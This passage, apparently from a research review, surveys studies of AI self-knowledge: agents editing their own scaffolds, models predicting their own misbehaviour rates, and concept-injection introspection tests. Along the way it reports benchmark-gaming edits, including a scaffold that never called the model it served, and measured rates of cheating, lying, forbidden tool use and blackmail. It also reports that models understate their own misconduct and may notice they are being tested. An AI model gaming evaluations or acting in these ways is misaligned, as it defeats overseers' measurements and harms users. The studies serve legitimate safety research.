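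*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes the design closest to a system reading about itself. A model attempts 60 tasks on a scaffold. The same model, on the same scaffold, then reads the scaffold's source code and the complete records of its attempts, decides what went wrong, and edits the code. The starting scaffold was 49 lines long and had no limit on how much text a command could return. GPT-5.6 Sol found that very long outputs were ending its runs and added a limit.

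Xu later tested Sol on a search benchmark that had not been used in the editing. Long outputs had crashed the original scaffold on 65 of the benchmark's tasks. With the edited scaffold, Sol answered 57 of those tasks correctly, and its overall score rose from 34 to 90 per cent. The agent had used its code and records to find a real cause of its own failures, and the repair worked on tasks that were not in those records. This result meets the documentary view's conditions for self-knowledge about as well as any existing one.

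GPT-5.6 Luna had the same kind of documentation and misread it. To save space, it added code that deleted old parts of a conversation, including users' requests and other information it still needed. When its runs became longer, Luna concluded from the records that it was repeating useless attempts, and over the next three rounds it cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Luna could work well with a good scaffold, since it scored 54.8 per cent with Codex, which OpenAI's engineers built. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write useful changes to a scaffold from the ability to benefit from them.

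An editor can raise an agent's score without understanding the agent. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) examined 21 cases in which an edited scaffold had raised the score significantly. On average, it attributed 54 per cent of the gain to tricks that exploited the benchmark and 14 per cent to extra computation. When Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own scaffold for a set of mathematics problems, its score rose by 48.6 percentage points, and the paper attributed the whole gain to such tricks. In another case, Opus 4.8 edited the scaffold of a small Qwen model for a game about household tasks. The success rate reached 100 per cent, but the new scaffold was a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the Qwen model.

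Agents also seem to need outside information about which attempts succeeded. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that revised their scaffolds from their own records without any test results. Their average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 68.2 to 67.4 per cent. Making several attempts with the original scaffold and letting the model pick the best raised the score to 72.3 per cent. Revision was more successful in the games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules and get frequent feedback.

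Where the improvements are genuine, much of what the agents learned applies to other models too. Limiting the length of outputs, for example, is good advice for almost any agent. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits and o3-mini did the test tasks, so one model read the code and another model's performance improved. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved six other models by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

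*Self-Harness* makes the best case that some of the knowledge is about a particular model. Its three models received different repairs. For instance, MiniMax M2.5 got rules for breaking out of unproductive loops, while GLM-5 got help keeping its settings from one command to the next. These differences reflect the models' habits, which come partly from their weights. But the models learned about their habits from records of their behaviour, much as someone might learn from a recording that she interrupts people. To show that a model had an advantage in reading its own records, researchers would have to give the same records to a different model and compare the repairs.

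### A missing experiment

These agents show that a model can make good use of its scaffold's code, but their scores measure the quality of the repairs and only indirectly the accuracy of any prediction. No published experiment appears to give a language model its own source code or configuration and measure whether it then predicts its own behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar came close, but they gave models descriptions of the situation, measured rates and test questions instead.

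The one-neuron example suggests that seeing the model's own code would help little, since models that behave differently can share the same code. A scaffold's configuration is more promising. For example, OpenClaw has a 20,000-character limit on workspace files. Researchers could put an instruction at the end of a longer file and ask the agent whether it would follow that instruction, with and without telling it about the limit. They could then ask another model the same question about the agent. If told about the limit, both should realise that the end of the file will be missing from the prompt. But OpenClaw also tells the agent to open the full file, and whether the agent does so depends on its weights.

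## Does a model use its own record better than an outsider does?

A record of measured behaviour can help a model predict itself in two ways. The text may contain information that any reader could use, or the model may combine the text with something only it has, such as how it reacts to a particular question. An outsider control distinguishes these by having another model make the same predictions about the model under test, using the same record. If the outsider predicts equally well, the record is useful, but the model gains no advantage from being its subject.

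Blandfort and Pawar built several controls of this kind into *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. They tested six smaller models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), from six companies in all. They ran each larger model with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low, for a total of twelve configurations.

### When does Llama give way?

Each of the nine evaluations has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, which measures how often a model gives up correct answers under pushback, the conditions are exam subjects. Six others cover exam accuracy, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, and blackmail and similar conduct by agents. The last two involve airline customer service, where customers demand things that company policy forbids.

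The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model gives way on 10 per cent of its correct answers in maths, 30 per cent in law and 50 per cent in philosophy. Predictions of 20, 30 and 40 per cent have a correlation of 1, because they rise in step with the measured rates, even though two of them are wrong. The same predictions in reverse order have a correlation of −1, and predictions unrelated to the rates score around 0. Llama-3.3-70B's answer of 0 per cent for every subject doesn't rank them, so it also counts as 0.

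When Llama was given the actual exam questions and the pushback, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates, which required no input from Llama, reached 0.37.

Measured rates depend partly on chance because each subject has only 20 questions. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor could expect, for each model and evaluation. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations, nine because the model never misbehaved, which left nothing to rank, and six because the measurements were too noisy. They also chose their prompts using one set of conditions, wrote down the results they expected, and then scored the predictions once on a separate set.

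### What the record adds

The table gives average correlations on that separate set. (The middle row covers eight of the nine evaluations.)

| Information in the prompt | Model about itself | Same model about AI in general | Claude Sonnet 4 about the model | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 | – |
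| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |

In the left-hand column, models given only a description of the situation can barely predict which conditions will make them go wrong. A record of their own rates elsewhere makes their predictions noticeably better, but still weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the typical score with the exact items was less than a third of what the noise ceilings allowed.

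The other columns suggest that the improvement doesn't depend on a model reading about itself, but each of these controls has a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading tables of rates than some of the models it was compared with. Averaging many models' answers cancels out their errors, so the average can beat a single model that has some self-knowledge. And the model under test still answers the question about AI in general, and might do so by considering what it would do itself.

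Two further checks avoid most of these problems. In one, each of the six smaller models read its own record and the other five models' records, and predicted the rates that each record left out. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when another model read it. Comparing each reader only with itself, to remove differences in skill, showed zero advantage from reading its own record. The advantage was no larger than 0.02 on any evaluation.

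This check also included something close to Perry's case of the shopper with the torn sack. In the original version, the record consisted of earlier exchanges in which the model appeared to state its own rates. In the new version, an introduction attributed the same exchanges to "another AI model" and named that model, even when the name was that of the model reading them. The models predicted equally well in both versions, so they didn't need to take the record as being about themselves to use it.

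The other check, called identity transfer, compares each model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. If the predictions draw on self-knowledge, they should fit the model's own behaviour best. With the exact items in the prompt, the fit was 0.27 for the model's own behaviour and 0.25 for other models' behaviour. In the earlier conditions used to choose prompts, the models had seemed to have a clear advantage in predicting their own exam accuracy and misuse of tools (0.17 and 0.21). In the final test, these advantages were 0.03 and −0.11.

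There is some evidence that models use information about themselves even when asked about another model. On the earlier exam data, when a model predicted how well another named model would do, its answers matched its own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). This is probably because a model that finds a question hard expects others to find it hard too. Its own difficulty with the question would be information that an outsider lacks, but the model uses it in the same way to predict itself and others.

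### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike, because knowing about AI systems in general is then enough. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's rates was peculiar to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The next table gives this share for six of the evaluations, alongside the correlations for predictions made from the exact items.

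| Evaluation | Conditions per model | Model-specific share | Model about itself | Same model about AI in general | Average of other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 23 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Cheating for points | 23 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Misuse of forbidden tools | 10 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Airline agent: handing over to a human | 7 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
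| Demographic bias | 33 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Airline agent: breaking policy | 7 | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

The exam results are weak evidence about self-knowledge, since models mostly find the same subjects hard. Demographic bias is a much fairer test because models differ in it, it has the most conditions, and each decision takes a single reply. Models still predicted their own behavior no better than the controls did, although five of the twelve configurations were excluded because their rates were too noisy.

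The airline evaluations have the second-most model-specific behaviour, or possibly the most, and they are the only ones where asking a model about itself clearly beat asking it about AI in general. But each of these correlations rests on only seven conditions per model. With so few, unrelated numbers often produce correlations of 0.4 in either direction, so the estimated shares of model-specific behaviour are also unreliable. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, or better.

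Tests of agents are also harder to interpret because the model making the prediction sees only how the conversation starts. An airline agent may take up to 40 steps in a conversation with a simulated customer, and even a person who knows herself well might fail to foresee how a long argument with a stranger will end. But in the blackmail evaluation, models saw the whole scenario, including all the emails, and in almost every case still predicted that their own rate would be near 0 per cent, while the measured rate was as high as 85 per cent in some of the lethal scenarios.

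The best method for that evaluation was to run the model on newly invented scenarios and count how often it misbehaved. This gave a correlation of 0.56, but averaged only 0.14 across all nine evaluations.

### Larger models

Larger models did not clearly know themselves better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them fairly, the correlation between the models' answers from a description alone and their behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the larger models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones.

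Reasoning affected the three larger models differently. It improved DeepSeek V4 Pro's predictions about itself by 0.19 and GPT-5.5's by 0.06, but worsened Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.03. DeepSeek's and GPT-5.5's predictions about AI in general improved more, by 0.28 and 0.26, so reasoning seems to have helped them read the test items better. The study did not include higher reasoning settings. On some agent evaluations, the larger models never misbehaved, either because they are safe or because they recognised that they were being tested. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

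### "I would not"

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI in general changes its answers, mostly in its own favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, models given a description estimated their own rate as 15 percentage points lower than that of AI in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate as 7 points higher. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirming on new data.

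Judging by the wording of the answers, this may be because models tend to state a policy ("I would not") and give a rate of exactly 0 when asked what they would do, but estimate a frequency when asked about AI in general. On single-turn test items, the same model gave a flat 0 for itself and a higher figure for AI in general in 27 per cent of pairs, and the reverse occurred in 3 per cent. A user who wants a forecast may therefore get something closer to a promise, which is the confusion described in Moran's objection.

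More documentation can make this worse. Adding an explanation of how each test worked to the description did not improve predictions overall. In the cheating evaluation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for itself fell from 75 per cent to 0 once it was told that the behaviour in question was choosing a wrong answer for points.

Models might have accurate information about their own behaviour but not disclose it. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in. They estimated the rate of a sensitive behaviour by comparing the answers for lists with and without it. These predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with measured behaviour, so deniability alone did not reveal any hidden self-knowledge.

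Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI in general to reduce the bias, but in their results this did not make the answers more accurate overall. Working from a description, models understated the measured rates by an average of 19 points when asked about themselves and 7 points when asked about AI in general, but the average size of the error was similar, at 25 and 27 points respectively. In the cheating evaluation, models' answers were on average only 2 points too low about themselves and 31 points too high about AI in general.

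### Rates and single decisions

The strongest objection to generalising from this study is that it scores rates. The models predicted their behaviour one item at a time, but the researchers averaged these predictions over each condition before comparing them with what happened. A model that predicted exactly which answers it would abandon would also get the averages right, but averaging could hide partial knowledge. For example, a model might correctly identify which questions it is least sure of within law and within history, but misjudge how often it abandons its answers in law compared with history. Its correlation over subjects would then be poor.

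Predicting a rate and predicting a reply also seem to be separate skills, since training models to predict their next reply barely changed their predictions of rates in the same study. Binder and colleagues and Naphade and colleagues reported self-advantages for particular replies, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own single decisions were slightly more useful than other models' explanations. Those results are compatible with finding no self-advantage for rates.

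Even so, a model isn't reliably better than an outsider at judging its own individual decisions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on records of which exam questions Llama had answered correctly. Given new questions without Llama's answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 per cent accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2 per cent. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

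Xiao and colleagues also tried putting a record in the prompt. For each new answer, they retrieved the five most similar past cases, each marked right or wrong. The record helped an outsider, Qwen3-32B, judge other models' answers. Its accuracy rose from 78.0 to 81.1 per cent on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, and from 80.7 to 83.3 per cent on answers by Gemma-3-27B.

Large models can be wrong about their own decisions, even quite simple ones. In one example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. With a short misleading statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini in all ten. Both models said the change would not affect their answer when they were shown the two versions and asked. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent chance that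 its code for a small task would call one of a list of built-in functions, reasoning that this was the standard solution. Its code did so in one of five attempts. An outsider could also make this kind of mistake, since it comes from relying on what is usual.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging can hide the advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its performance. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activations did just as well overall. The researchers suspected that this was because models tend to get the same questions right, so they looked separately at cases where the models diverged. In those cases, a model's own activations were consistently more informative for factual questions, but not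 for mathematics. This fits the idea that each model remembers somewhat different facts.

That result shows that a classifier can find the information inside the model, but not that the model can put it into words. Blandfort and Pawar's data contain weak evidence that models can do something similar in words. After they removed what the other models' average behaviour could explain, predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's own rates, mostly from sycophancy and demographic bias. Careful reading of the items could also produce this correlation. They also tested whether answers about "you" differed from answers about AI in general in the direction of the model's actual peculiarities, and found no such tendency.

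*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an interpretation that could cover both kinds of result. It holds that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each can draw on its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. On that account, a model should have an advantage in predicting itself when a question triggers the same associations as the behaviour it asks about, which a question like "How often do you give way in law?" may not do.

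No other group appears to have published a replication or critique of *Strangers to Themselves*, so its results for rates rest on one study and its choice of models. If they hold, they are evidence against the claim that a model gets more from its own record than another reader can, but not against the documentary view. What Llama learns from its record can be true even though Claude Sonnet 4 reads that record better.

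The documentary view requires a model to apply what it has read to cases the record leaves out, and the models did this poorly. When asked about a subject the record omits, Llama would do better with the record than without it, but a different model given the same text would do at least as well.

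## Does a description of its mechanism help a model report internal states?

A record of Llama's behaviour is as useful to another model as it is to Llama, because both can read everything in it. But someone who reads a model's conversation can't see its activations, which shape its next word. If a document helped a model report on its activations, the model would learn something that an outsider couldn't learn from the same document. To test this, researchers need to know what the activations contain, so they put something there themselves.

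### Planting a thought

Researchers call the technique concept injection. To inject the concept of bread, for example, they first ask the model to talk about bread and record its activations in one layer just before it replies. They repeat this for many other words and subtract the average, which removes whatever the requests have in common. The list of numbers that remains is a steering vector for bread. If they add it to the activations strongly enough, the model starts bringing up bread whatever the topic.

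In the test, the researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. In an injection trial, they add the bread vector while the model reads and answers the question. In a control trial, they use the same prompt but add nothing.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran this test on Claude models in 2025 for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting the injection and naming the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the network). In 100 control trials, the publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

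A reply counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect the thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, a model that had already written about bread could have inferred what had happened from its own words, as any reader could. Lindsey warns that the rest of a successful reply may still be confabulation. For example, the experiment could not confirm Opus 4.1's claim that the thought seemed "overly intense".

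The prompt for this test already briefly describes what may be happening inside the model, and that description seems to matter. When Lindsey omitted it and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection itself. A fuller description might therefore help more.

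### An injection that leaves no trace in the text

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. The first of two conversation turns contains an explanation of the experiment and a reply that the researchers wrote in advance. While the model processes this turn, the researchers add the steering vector to layers 21 to 42, and the program caches the results of the attention steps. The researchers remove the vector before the second turn. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought, begin its reply with "The answer is", and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

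The conversation is identical with and without the injection, so another model that read it could only guess whether a vector had been injected. The model has written nothing under the vector's influence, and the vector is gone by the time the question arrives. Any difference in the answer must therefore come through the cached results of the earlier computation, contrary to Sarkar's argument that a model can't draw on such a computation when it explains itself.

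The researchers described the intervention in four ways:

- The accurate framing: they inject concepts into the model's activations.
- The false framing: they have fine-tuned the model's weights to favour a concept.
- The vague framing: they do something unspecified that makes a concept more salient, and the question is whether any concept seems salient "right now".
- The poetic framing: concepts may "echo" or "reverberate" through the model's processing.

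They combined each framing with six choices of background document, for 24 conditions. The most relevant document first tells the model that it may have heard it can't introspect, but that this is incorrect. It then explains that information in a transformer flows up through the layers at each token and, through the cache, from earlier tokens to later ones. It concludes that later computation can draw on earlier internal states. The abstract of Lindsey's paper follows, reporting that models sometimes notice injected concepts, though unreliably.

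The alternatives to the introspection document were no document, meaningless Latin filler, a poetic text about attention, a history of introspection in human psychology, and a cheerful text about gardening. The gardening text copies the opening of the introspection document, but the supposed impossibility is growing vegetables on a small balcony. Each of the four texts controlled for the introspection document's length, subject or tone.

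### From 0.3 to 39.9 per cent

With the accurate framing and no document, injection barely changed the probability of a "yes" answer, which was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. With the introspection document, injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. These figures are averages over nine concepts, with ten versions of each steering vector.

To compare conditions, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to trials with and without an injection:

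accuracy = ½ × (probability of "yes" with an injection + probability of "no" without one)

A model that always says "no" scores 50 per cent. With the introspection document, Qwen scored about 70 per cent, the average of 39.9 and 99.2.

The researchers used the logit lens, as Sandoval did with Llama, and found a strong lean towards "yes" around layers 58 to 62 in injection trials. This lean weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. Qwen may therefore carry information about the injection in its earlier layers even when its most likely answer is "no".

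Random disturbance had much less effect. In 16 of the conditions, the researchers replaced each steering vector with random numbers of the same overall size. The random numbers raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the real vectors.

A text about the model's mechanism substantially improved its reports of a state that no reader of the conversation could see. This is the most direct evidence that self-documentation can improve such reports. But the document describes transformers in general, not Qwen specifically, and the state would not normally arise. A model that can report an injected concept isn't necessarily better at explaining why it ranked 9.11 above 9.8.

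### The false description worked too

If the document helped because Qwen understood what was happening to it, an accurate description of the intervention should have worked better than a false one. The table shows percentage accuracy for the conditions most relevant to this question.

| Model | Framing | No document | Introspection document | Best result with another document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
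| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Accurate | 50 | 70 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | False | 52 | 84 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Vague | 68 | 72–84 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Accurate | 55 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accurate | 75 | 38 | – |

With the introspection document in the prompt, the smaller Qwen model did better when the researchers falsely told it that they had changed its weights. A "yes" in that condition is right that the researchers had done something to favour a concept, but wrong about what they had done. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can't tell exactly how they intervened.

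The vague framing gave good results even without a document, and the Latin filler improved them more than any other text. However, the question in this framing is easier. A model whose cached results contain traces of the concept "bread" could truthfully answer that a concept seems salient without detecting that anyone had put it there.

The researchers tested the two larger models with fewer versions of the vectors, and these models responded to the introspection document in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 per cent accuracy with it, but under the accurate framing every document brought the model to between 79 and 94 per cent. It reached 96.6 per cent with the poetic text under the false framing.

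Llama-3.3-70B was already 75.2 per cent accurate with no document. With the introspection document, it said "yes" in 97 per cent of trials without an injection, and its accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent. These figures imply that it said "yes" in about 73 per cent of trials with an injection, so it was more likely to report an injected thought when there was none than when there was one. The document was equally true of all three models, and only their weights determined how it affected their answers.

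### Understanding, permission or just more text

The best evidence that the document's content mattered comes from the smaller Qwen model. The introspection document raised its accuracy by 20 percentage points under the accurate framing and 32 under the false one, far more than any other text did. The gardening text had the same encouraging tone, and the psychology text was also about introspection, so neither tone nor topic alone explains the gain.

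The explanation of the cache might have helped Qwen find the right information by influencing which cached results its attention heads drew on. Qwen can't choose where to look quite as a person using a manual can, because every forward pass includes attention to earlier tokens, whether or not the prompt describes it. If the explanation did influence attention, that effect did not depend on a correct account of the intervention.

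The document might instead have given the model permission to say "yes". Developers often train assistants to deny having thoughts or inner states, and the document begins by contradicting that denial. In the simplest version of this explanation, the document made the model more willing to say "yes" regardless of what was going on inside it. That fits Llama fairly well but can't account for the result in Qwen. Without an injection, the document raised Qwen's probability of saying "yes" from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, about a fourfold increase in the odds. The same increase with an injection would have raised the probability from 0.3 to about 1.2 per cent, but it rose to 39.9 per cent.

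A better explanation is that the model already had a signal of the injection, but a learned habit of denial kept it from affecting the answer. Weakening that habit should then make the model answer "yes" more often mainly when the signal is present. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found this pattern in Google's Gemma3-27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). When they removed an activation direction responsible for much of the model's tendency to refuse requests, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They gave the model no document about its mechanism, so a model can improve this much without learning how it works.

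Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that talk of manipulating a model's internals may trigger the denial, and that a sufficiently convincing document can overcome it. A question about which concept seems salient may never trigger the denial, which would explain why the vague framing works without the introspection document. They have not tested this hypothesis.

The remaining possibility is that almost any long text changes how the model responds. This fits Qwen2.5-72B's improvement with every document and the Latin filler's success under the vague framing. It doesn't fit the smaller Qwen model's results under the other framings, where the filler made little difference. Probably no single explanation covers all three models.

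*Latent Introspection* now describes its result more cautiously. The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, attributes the improvement to "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms", while the paper's latest version attributes it to "a document arguing that AI introspection is possible". The new wording is better supported because the experiment did not test the explanation of the mechanism separately from the assurance that introspection is possible and the report that other models have managed it.

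More description doesn't always help, either. Macar and colleagues compared seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. One included hints about what an injection would be like, such as a strong association or a word "on the tip of your tongue". Both models missed more injections and raised more false alarms with this prompt than with Lindsey's original wording. A sceptical prompt, which understated how often injections occurred and included an instruction to be conservative, still produced moderate detection and no false alarms.

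Researchers could separate understanding from permission by giving a model the assurance with a false explanation of the mechanism and, separately, the true explanation without the assurance. They could also ask the model for a prediction that the document supports but does not state. For example, deleting the cache and recomputing the first turn from its text, without the steering vector, would remove the trace of the injection. A model that understood the explanation should predict that it could no longer detect the injection.

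### Would it say yes to anything?

These results matter only if the model says "yes" because it detects the injection. A steering vector might instead make the model more agreeable or less sure of itself. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. In another check, Lindsey used a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it, but Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections.

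In the smaller Qwen model, under the accurate framing, injection changed the answers to easy factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the answers about injection did. With the introspection document, the answers about injection moved by 39.1 points, more than any of the controls.

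Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, devised harder controls for Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They kept the format of Lindsey's prompt, including the statement that half the trials were controls, but changed what the researcher claimed to be doing. In one version, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29 per cent of its coherent replies. In another version, the question was whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, and Qwen answered yes in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies.

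At these layers, Qwen still said "yes" more often to the real question about injected thoughts. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection, based only on a transcript with no evidence either way. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the layers where the two rates differed as evidence of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in this when they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that an equally long prompt about Qwen itself also produced few detections. With a short prompt about another model, some of the difference remained.

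The probabilities behind the answers also provide evidence, but the results differ between models. Macar and colleagues recount Victor Godet's finding that injection pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much on "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injected thoughts. In the middle layers of Lederman and Mahowald's two models, however, injection greatly raised the odds of "yes" on the introspection question, even in trials where the final answer was "no". It mostly lowered them on ordinary questions whose answer is "no". Godet later found that the Mistral model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers, so a general push towards "yes" can't fully explain the results even for that model.

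### Noticing without naming

A model may detect an injection without correctly naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen and Llama on 821 concepts. At the best layer for each model, Qwen detected 53.9 per cent of injections and correctly named 13.9 per cent, while Llama detected 31.7 per cent and correctly named 12.9 per cent. Neither model raised a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

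"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words regardless of which concept was injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have resembled it, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" in the opening turn with the concept word itself. At the layers where this helped most, Qwen's correct naming rose by 17.7 percentage points and its detection by 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it in the middle or later layers. In the third, wrong guesses came about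 12 words into the reply, while right ones came later, after an average of up to 43 words.

On this account, a model first detects that something is odd. If the vector is still active, the model's text may then drift towards the concept, so that the model names it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that the concept itself remains available to the model. After removing the vector, they gave the smaller Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. A general tendency to write "bread" would not help it pick the right digit. They measured the result in bits of information, where guessing scores 0 and perfect identification 3.17. Under the accurate framing, the introspection document raised the score from 0.61 to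 1.05 bits.

That improvement was uneven across concepts. The model picked "programming" 99.7 per cent of the time when that was the correct answer, and "truth" 95.6 per cent, but it also chose these two for many of the other concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread. The predictions also come from layer 62, before the signal weakens, so they are more accurate than the model's written answers would have been.

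Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the vector's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. In the smaller Qwen model, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, but the two larger models showed no significant link. Even in the smaller model, detection was no better than chance in the condition with the best identification (1.66 bits). The ability to identify which concept is present seems at least partly separate from the ability to detect that someone put it there.

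### When the words alone plant the idea

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel ask what models are detecting in Lindsey's test. Every trial is either normal or contains an injection, so a model that can tell only that something is unusual will look as if it can detect interventions on its activations. For *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept, can't stop thinking about it and must bring it up in every reply.

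When Gemma-3-27B could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9 per cent of the real cases and 48.5 per cent of the cases where the researchers had only changed the prompt. A model forced to choose might reasonably use "injection" for any attempt to influence it, so the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B classified 40.2 per cent of real injections as injections and 37.6 per cent as prompt manipulation. None of the models that had passed the simpler test could reliably tell the two apart.

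Pearson-Vogel and colleagues answer that changing the prompt also changes the activations. A model might have access to an unusual state and be mistaken about where it came from, like someone who thinks the ringing in her ears is a sound in the room. Singh and colleagues agree that a real internal monitor could make this mistake. But they argue that success in Lindsey's test can't establish that a model has such a monitor, because a general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain the success equally well.

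Two details limit what the failures show. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-70B said that nothing had happened in 55 per cent of the trials where the prompt openly told it to obsess over something. The model often missed manipulation it could read in the prompt, so a lack of access to its activations can't explain all its mistakes. In the main version of the experiment, this model got its best results when the vector was injected at layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early goes through almost all of the same processing as the words of the prompt, so it may be harder to tell apart from them than one added two thirds of the way up.

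The studies also disagree about Qwen2.5-72B. Singh and colleagues found that it missed every real injection when choosing between two options. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found weak detection without a document, but high accuracy once they added any text. A model's failure to report an injection under one prompt is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect the injection.

### Features that hold back a "yes"

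Macar and colleagues traced which features in Gemma3-27B affected its answer. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, are active by default and make the model more likely to answer "no". An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Some of these suppressing features respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to things like exclamations in informal writing. Each has a small effect, but together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer "yes".

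To test this, the researchers reset the gates during an injection to the values they had without one. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from an injection into a normal run made the model report a nonexistent thought in up to 25.1 per cent of cases. Resetting the gates impaired naming much less than detection, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two.

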